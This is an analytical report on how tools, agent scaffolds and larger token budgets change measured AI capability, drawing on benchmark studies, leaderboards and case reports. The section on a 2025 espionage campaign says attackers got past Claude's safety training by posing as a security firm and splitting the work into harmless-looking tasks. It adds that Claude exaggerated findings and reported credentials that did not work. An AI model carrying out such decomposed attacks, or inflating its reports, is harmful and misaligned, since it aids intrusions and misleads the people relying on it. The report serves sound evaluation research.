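Where the data allow, the gain from tools can be measured by comparing a model that has them with a larger model that doesn't. The gain is expressed as a multiple of training compute, and this method needs no assumption about how performance rises with compute. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and one other tool. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, tools brought no significant improvement, which counts as a gain of 1.

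Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance on the relevant benchmarks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The increase in running costs varied much more, from none to a hundredfold or higher.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results that other researchers had chosen to publish, often on benchmarks that showed a technique at its best. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so tools may not explain the whole difference between them. And when a larger model has had too little training for its size, it scores lower than it should, which makes the enhancement look better. For example, the main estimate for step-by-step prompting was a gain of about 9 on several benchmarks,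 but with newer models that were probably better trained for their size, it was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

The measure also breaks down when extra training barely helps, as Naptime illustrates. In Meta's results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.02 on buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05. Davidson and colleagues guess that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. If that also holds for the Turbo versions, a tenfold increase added 0.03 to the score. At that rate, matching Naptime's single-attempt score of 0.71 would take 22 more tenfold increases, which is absurd. The number is so large because a larger model was hardly any better at this test without tools. Davidson and colleagues recognise the problem and decline to give a figure for many agent scaffolds, since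 a bare model cannot do the tasks at all.

One also cannot multiply the gains from several techniques to find their joint effect. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too few studies of combinations to check. The survey is good evidence that cheap additions to a model can matter as much as a much larger training run, but I would not rely on any single multiple in it.

### How tool use moved into the models

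In 2024, developers of frameworks like Naptime had to supply much of the skill in using them. Since then, developers have trained that skill into the models. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o3 and o4-mini when and how to use tools. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training in *ReTool* to teach models to use a code interpreter in the middle of a chain of reasoning.

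Two searches for software flaws show that a search strategy can come from the people who set up the model or from the model itself. Big Sleep's researchers gave their agent a recent code change and told it to look for related problems, because they knew from experience that where there is one flaw, there are often similar ones. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no custom scaffold. While examining a program that processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. Without anyone suggesting it, the model then searched the history of past changes, found an earlier security fix and looked for places that still had the same problem.

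The project found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, which Anthropic's staff and outside researchers helped confirm. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a separate project, the same model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Glazunov and Brand's warning no longer describes what these systems can do, though it was reasonable in 2024. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a more recent security benchmark.

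Training can teach a model to use a debugger, but the model still needs the debugger to watch code run. Current models still do better with tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web access and code execution, according to the results summary *Humanity's Last Exam*. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a wider gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 42.7% to 60.0%. DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The Mythos run with tools could also compress its history and continue for up to 3 million tokens, so some of its gain may have come from a larger token budget.

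Evaluators may no longer need a security expert to design a special framework to reveal a model's ability, though which tool-providing scaffold they choose can still matter. A test that forbids tools is now less informative about how a model performs in use, because developers train models on the assumption that tools will be available.

### A case outside the laboratory

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, open-source security tools. Most of their own development work went into connecting these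 tools to the model and tracking the operation. Anthropic concludes that the capability came from coordinating ordinary resources rather than from technical invention.

People still directed the campaign by choosing the targets and approving the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter account, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, while the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. That percentage describes effort, not the AI's share of the result. In one illustrative sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

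Claude also often exaggerated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. Naptime's controller could confirm a crash automatically, but much of what a spy wants to know cannot be checked that way. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and does not compare the results with what the same group could have done without them. The case therefore shows that such a combination worked against real targets, but not how much the AI added.

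The attackers got past Claude's safety training partly by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm and partly by splitting the operation into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried them out without detecting their combined purpose. Checking each request separately had the same weakness as checking Spera's two agents separately, because the harm came from the combination.

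## How much does the choice of scaffold change the score?

Giving a model tools and room to reason can turn near-total failure into success, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Nearly every scaffold now provides a command line and a loop in which the model acts and sees the result, so evaluators also need to know how much the choice among them matters. In reports from 2026, the difference ranges from under one percentage point to nearly 48. The results differ mostly because the researchers compared different scaffolds and models and reported different statistics.

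### Where the differences are large

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* provides the most careful evidence for large effects, reporting a 28-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds. Its author, Jason Starace, preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, and planned for each of five models to attempt 139 general-assistant questions three times. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. In another, a planner divided up the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out.

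The 28-point gap depends on how one treats a technical fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error that the test software could not read, mostly when Opus and Sonnet used the two planning scaffolds. Dropping the affected runs gives the 28-point gap, while counting them as failures gives a gap of 14 points. Counting them as failures penalises the planning scaffolds for a fault unrelated to planning. But the fault arose when a model fetched web pages, so dropping those runs may overstate the same scaffolds' scores if the questions that needed web pages were harder. The true gap is probably between these two figures.

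The scaffolds also had different tools: ReAct had an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the planning scaffolds had a text editor and a simpler web search. Opus gained about equally from both planning scaffolds, so its gains may partly reflect the better tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides cleaner evidence because its scores differed between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. On the easier questions, it scored only 22.6% when it planned first and then executed, well below its score with the planner, actor and rater.

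Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, which may have made the scaffolds look more important than they are in normal use. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that turning off reasoning lowered one Qwen model's score on hard coding tasks by 11 points in a minimal scaffold but slightly raised it in two elaborate ones. The test had only 45 tasks, but the result is consistent with the idea that a planning scaffold partly replaces reasoning the model would otherwise do itself.

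The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs the same models in several scaffolds, has reported even larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, quotes the leaderboard's results on 50 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for this kind of work, and 34% with a generalist scaffold. Between the same two scaffolds, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points.

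These figures show how much a badly suited scaffold can lower the score, but not how much scores differ between two well-suited scaffolds. Even a good scaffold scores poorly if it isn't properly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### Where the differences are small

METR's February 2026 comparison involved only scaffolds that suited the work. It measured each system's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a human when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. METR used two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose actions and rate them. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, but these products did not clearly beat METR's scaffolds.

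METR also checked whether its tests had put the products at a disadvantage. It read transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of spaces or line breaks. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. But the study covers only two models, and finding no clear winner does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

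*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which found differences of 0 to 8 points in success rate, has a similar limitation. It ran two models once on each of 50 tasks, and the 95% interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points. The 40-fold difference in tokens is far too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates the difference in cost, because agents resend most of their earlier text at every step and providers charge less for repeated text. The scaffolds may also have counted tokens differently. In Liu and Han's experiments, the most expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, depending on the model and the tasks.

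Liu and Han also measured how much the results change when the same setup runs again, which most comparisons leave out. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same setup also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

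A few pairings of model and scaffold did behave differently. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 of Qwen's attempts, and all but one failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The average difference between scaffolds across models can therefore be close to zero even when the choice of scaffold matters a lot for one model.

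### Why ranges and variance shares give different answers

The smallest figure in the debate comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the software benchmark. They ran three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These are the success rates, in percent, with averages added:

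| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 97.1 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 94.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 93.9 |

The best and worst scaffolds differ by 3 points on average and by 7.5 points for Inkling, even though the choice of scaffold explains only 0.3% of the variance in scores. The percentage is small because the total variance includes all the variation among individual attempts. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so at an average success rate *p* the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.939 × 0.061 ≈ 0.057. The scaffold averages lie 0.4 points above, 1.7 below and 1.3 above the overall average. The mean of these squared deviations is about 0.00016, or 0.3% of 0.057.

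Even a very large effect has a modest share on this measure. If two scaffolds make equally many attempts and their success rates differ by *d*, the scaffold's share of the variance is

(*d*/2)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

For Opus's GAIA scores of 56% and 84%, the choice of scaffold explains 0.14² / (0.7 × 0.3), or about 9%, of the variance in outcomes. A scaffold can thus turn a mediocre score into a good one even though most of the variance comes from the difficulty of the tasks, differences in which tasks suit which system, and luck.

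Dan and colleagues attribute 2.65% of the total variance to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to their interaction, meaning how well the scaffold fits the model. Someone choosing a system cares more about the variance between systems, which is the sum of these three. The model accounts for 80% of it, and the scaffold and the interaction account for the other fifth, at 9% and 11%.

A range is easier to understand, but it grows with the number of scaffolds tested. If scores across scaffolds followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scaffolds would differ by 11 points on average, and nine would span about 30. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports a range of 29.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across nine scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. It compares this with the 8.8-point range among the thirty best submissions. But those thirty were chosen for their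 high scores, so their scores were bound to be close.

Some of the apparent effect of changing scaffolds may also come from changes within a scaffold. Three submissions used the same model and EPAM's scaffold on different dates, and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The 23-percentage-point difference between the lowest and highest scores could reflect a new version of the scaffold, more attempts per task or something else that the leaderboard does not record.

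Both statistics also depend on how different the models are. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that a leaderboard had placed close together and ran them in three scaffolds built to range from minimal to elaborate. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models, so the standard deviation was about 2.8 times as large. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compared a more varied group of models across many benchmarks, found the opposite, with model effects spanning 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

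These results are compatible. When models are nearly equal in ability, the choice of model changes the score little, so the scaffold accounts for most of the variation in scores. This applies to a buyer choosing among the leading models, but the differences between models are much larger for someone choosing between a leading model and a cheap one.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, divides up the differences between coding agents with item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for educational tests. The method starts from a table with a row for each run, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 for success or failure. For SWE-bench Verified this means 166 runs, 500 tasks and 83,000 results. If a run has ability *θ*, a task has difficulty *b* and the chance of success is *p*, then

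ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *b*.

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With one unit more ability it is 73%, and with two it is 88%. Because each task has its own difficulty, a run gets no credit or blame for how hard the benchmark is. Bulut then splits ability into three terms,

*θ* = *μ* + *γ* + *δ*,

where *μ* belongs to the model, *γ* to the scaffold and *δ* to the particular pair. If abilities simply added up, *δ* would always be zero.

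The method assumes that each term follows a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates the three variances. On the full leaderboard, they are 1.66 for models (53% of their sum), 1.19 for scaffolds (38%) and 0.29 for pairs (9%).

These shares are hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a run's ability is one unit above average and neither its model nor its scaffold appears in any other run, the method divides that unit in proportion to the estimated variances, crediting about 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair. The scaffold could have caused the entire difference, but the leaderboard has no other runs of that model or scaffold that would show this.

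To avoid this problem, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, until no such runs remained. This left 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. In this set, the model's share is 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pair's 5%. The estimates are rough because there are so few systems, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%.

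The scaffold's share fell by almost two thirds in the smaller set, mostly because the estimated variance of the models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. The estimated variance of the scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the smaller set would have been about 30%. The drop in share therefore doesn't mean that poor data had made scaffolds look almost three times as important as they are.

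Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, provides better data. More than half of its 55 models were tested in several scaffolds, and most runs attempted each task five times. Bulut's analysis of 143 runs attributes 88% of the variation in scores to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing of the two. The interval for the scaffold's share is much narrower here, from 4% to 14%.

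Small shares can still matter in practice. In the smaller SWE-bench set, the scaffold term has a standard deviation of √0.85, or about 0.92. Replacing an average scaffold with one that is one standard deviation better would raise a task's chance of success from 50% to 72%. The same step on Terminal-Bench would raise it from 50% to 62%.

None of these figures shows the effect of switching only the scaffold, because the competing teams chose their models and scaffolds together. The pair term includes luck, new scaffold versions and different numbers of attempts, as well as how well the model and scaffold match. It is also sensitive to bad data. Keeping two runs with faulty result files, which Bulut removed, would have made its variance more than five times as large.

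### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

A weak model may need a scaffold to keep track of its plan, check its work and recover from errors, while a stronger one can do these things unaided. Software repair results collected by Guo and colleagues support this idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of tasks depending on the scaffold, whereas Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%.

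That comparison is flawed because the later range covers only three scaffolds instead of six. Its lowest score also came from Opus 4 and the next lowest from Opus 4.5, so part of the remaining gap may be a difference between models. Scores cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for gains at the top, but this does not explain the narrowing, because the effect also shrank when measured in odds. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best multiplied the odds of success by 2.3 for the older model and by 1.3 for the newer ones.

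*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models gain less from a more complex scaffold. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, OpenHands beat the simpler mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. In the paper's own experiments with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, the more capable models also gained less from the complex scaffold on software repair.

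On more open-ended work, such as building a whole program, Hu and colleagues found that stronger models benefited more from a complex scaffold. Naptime's tools likewise helped the stronger models most. In a separate test by Hu and colleagues, an improved scaffold raised the program-building scores of Qwen3.7-Max by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 6.2. But compressing the model's history could lower the score, and so could delegating work to general-purpose copies. Hu and colleagues ran all their models without reasoning, so their results call for the same caution as the GAIA study.

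That study directly tested Starace's prediction that more capable models would have smaller gaps, and found that it held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. With the faulty runs removed, the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds on the easier questions were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions they were 26, 22 and 28. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, had gaps of 4 and 6 points, so sensitivity to the scaffold may depend more on the developer or the particular model than on general ability.

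The size of the scaffold's effect also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of failures. In the table from SWE-Bench Pro V2, scores vary across scaffolds by 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest model, and by only 1.7 points for Kimi K3. But a better scaffold reduced Inkling's failures from 15.9% to 8.4% and Kimi K3's from 4.0% to 2.3%, preventing a little under half of the failures in each case. For a user who runs thousands of tasks and has to repair each failure by hand, the better scaffold removes a similar share of the repair work with either model.

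The claim therefore holds fairly well for software repair, where a simple loop is now enough for most tasks, but not in general. The exceptions come from harder, less structured work, where evaluators have the least experience with what makes a good scaffold.

### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Rankings are usually more stable than scores. In Bulut's smaller SWE-bench set, two models swapped places in only 2 of 15 comparisons between scaffolds, and the gaps were small both times. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated the strength of 25 models without using results from Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2.

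The variances in Bulut's analysis explain both the stability and its limits. Suppose one picks two models at random and tests both in two scaffolds. A swap happens when the pair terms are large enough to outweigh the difference between the models. If all the terms follow normal distributions, the chance of a swap is

arccos(*r*) / π, where *r* = *σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(pair)].

The variances from the smaller SWE-bench set, 5.11 and 0.31, give a chance of 11%, close to the observed 2 in 15. If the models were so similar that their variance only equaled that of the pair term, the chance would be 33%. A ranking of a broad group of models can therefore be reliable overall even though the order of the top few changes with the scaffold.

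Zhang and colleagues report that, in their experiment with closely matched models, changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum possible, because two models cannot change places in all three comparisons among three scaffolds. But random rankings would produce 4.5 reversals on average, and some of the score gaps behind the reported reversals were only half a point. The experiment shows that the test could not rank these models reliably, but it gives little evidence that each scaffold favours a different model.

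The stability of model rankings also varies by benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated how similar the rankings of the same models would be under two scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on a web navigation benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the web benchmark runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Even so, stable rankings on coding tasks do not justify assuming that rankings are stable on other tasks.

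A scaffold can also hide the differences between models by doing the task for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were needed to reveal the differences, because the original scoring checked the form of the submission and gave invented records the same marks as real ones.

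A stricter test than preserving a ranking is to predict the score of a combination before anyone runs it. Bulut hid some runs, fitted the item response model to the others and predicted the hidden scores from the names of the model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 hidden runs combined a model and a scaffold that the remaining data contained only separately. On Terminal-Bench, 102 runs had a model and a scaffold that both appeared in other runs. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

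| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Item response model | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Model average plus scaffold average minus overall average | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Average of all other runs | 19.3 | 18.4 |

Knowing the model removes most of the prediction error. Also knowing the scaffold helps slightly on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench. Adding up average scores predicts poorly because a scaffold's average depends on which models its users chose, so running a scaffold only with strong models inflates its average. When the remaining data contained only the model or only the scaffold, the item response model's error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

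An average error of 4 to 7 points is small enough to distinguish a strong system from a weak one, but too large to rank the thirty best SWE-bench submissions, which lie within 8.8 points of each other. The error can also be much larger for unusual pairs of model and scaffold. In the smaller SWE-bench set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with EPAM's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38 to 39% with two others.

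## What do more computing time and more agents reveal?

Comparisons of scaffolds usually give every system a similar budget, but a user with money or patience can exceed that budget. *Serial* compute lets one agent work for longer, so it can explore, check its work and repair mistakes. *Parallel* compute lets many agents attempt the task at once, and any of them may succeed. Both can turn failure into success without changing the model, though how much they help depends heavily on the task.

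### Capability as a curve

Because results depend on the budget, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that a model's capability is a curve and not a single score. McFadyen and colleagues draw the curve from long runs. For each attempt *i*, they record the best score *s*ᵢ, which on most benchmarks is 1 or 0, and the number of tokens *κ*ᵢ that the agent had used when it first reached that score. The height of the curve at budget *t* is the average over all *N* attempts,

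*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · [*κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A curve defined this way can never fall, because each attempt is scored on its best answer, even if the agent later replaces it with a worse one. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Someone who can't tell which answer is best will get worse results than the curve suggests.

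AISI's first evidence came from hacking experiments with Irregular, a security company, which *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described in March 2026. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compressed the history so that agents could continue after it outgrew their context. The models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. With similar scaffolding, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

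AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. A run cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense of such a study comes from repeating many tasks many times, and AISI says its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

In software engineering, the gain from a larger token budget seems to depend on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, without specifying whether these are percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.3 on TerminalBench, but they started from the largest budgets in published evaluations, about 7 million tokens or more, by which point the agents had already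 made most of their gains. METR also started from a large budget, 8 million tokens, when it found that a fourfold increase barely changed Claude Code's result.

On HealthBench, increasing the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI explains this by saying that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. This fits most of the results, but the agents also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and they gained 8.3 points there even when they weren't told whether their answers were right. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that HealthBench's grader, or a poor match between the benchmark and their scaffold, may be hiding improvements.

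To benefit from more time, agents also have to keep using it. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested this on 50 circuit design tasks by running one model at five levels of reasoning effort. Between two and six hours, the two highest levels gained 10 and 6 points, and the other three gained nothing. At the lowest level, every run that failed had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. The paper also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in five scaffolds. Their scores ranged from 56 to 72% after two hours, and the range narrowed to 80 to 86% after six. Some of the differences between scaffolds in short tests may therefore be differences in speed.

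### Why a cap hides the longest tasks

To estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, an evaluator runs it on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, typically of the form

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* ln *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* the time the task takes a skilled person. The 50% horizon is then e^(*a*/*b*). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*b*), so a horizon means little unless one knows the success rate behind it.

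On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the estimated 80% horizon of the best models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. To see why the budget matters so much, AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to *t*^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0. If a task of length *t* needs at least *ct*^α tokens, then with a cap of *B* tokens no agent can finish a task longer than

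*t*ₘₐₓ = (*B*/*c*)^(1/α).

A token budget that is large enough for short tasks can be too small for long ones, which a model will then fail however able it is. For example, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

By this formula, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens should lengthen *t*ₘₐₓ by a factor of between 20 and 72. The measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so tests under the lower cap considerably understated what models could do, but the cap was not the only reason models failed. The formula is also rough. AISI says a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens and a one-hour task uses millions, a much steeper rise than an exponent of 1.0 or less would give.

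A token cap also makes progress look slower. It has little effect on an old model's measured horizon, because the model would fail the long tasks anyway, but a growing effect on those of newer models. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate also held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or growing about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

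Time limits can distort comparisons in the same way. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit layout benchmark, GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The difference in their scores therefore reflects speed as well as design quality.

Long horizons are hard to measure even with a generous budget. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and had timed people on only five of them. The post also points out that the time a person needs for a task can exaggerate its difficulty. Counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 readers with a page each could do it in a minute.

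### One long attempt or ten short ones?

McFadyen and colleagues compared ways of using the same budget. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks from five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, they told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other, they told it whether the answer was right or, for HealthBench, its score. A separate model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

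Allowing the model to resubmit raised success on every benchmark. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The feedback served as a perfect verifier. A programmer with good tests may have something close to that, but someone with a new scientific question does not. Most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens, although on TerminalBench 39% of unsuccessful attempts with feedback did run out. A larger token budget would not have helped the repetitive attempts unless something also pushed the model to try a new approach.

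The researchers then used the recorded runs to work out what would happen if a fixed total budget went to one long attempt or to ten attempts a tenth as long. These are the success rates at the full budget, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
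| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 0.2 million |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 0.02 million |

On the first three benchmarks, the agent has to build on its work over many steps, so a short attempt often ends before it makes much progress. Answering a question takes far fewer tokens, so starting new attempts soon becomes more useful than extending one. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt, though the test had only 12 problems.

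HealthBench is the most revealing case, because its scores barely changed with one longer attempt but rose by 28 points with ten separate attempts. However, the table counts ten attempts as a success if any one of them succeeds, and a patient who receives ten pieces of medical advice has no grader to pick out the best.

The best strategy can also change with the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on just 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%.

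AI agents seem to do better at machine-learning research when they make many attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher writing as joelbkr recalls that colleagues expected results on RE-Bench, a set of such research tasks, to level off soon. Single attempts did tend to level off over time, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Choosing the best result was easy because the agents could usually see their scores as they worked. The researcher acknowledges that METR does not yet know which kinds of tasks stop benefiting from more tokens.

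### Large teams in mathematics

Mathematics suits large teams of agents because a proof checker can verify the result, and often each of its parts. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

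OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Because of this result, the staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them that solution as a starting point. Later, the staff used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

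The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, 2,600 times the total that AISI allowed for one attempt at a hacking task. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so most of their output was not communication, although a few messages may have been decisive.

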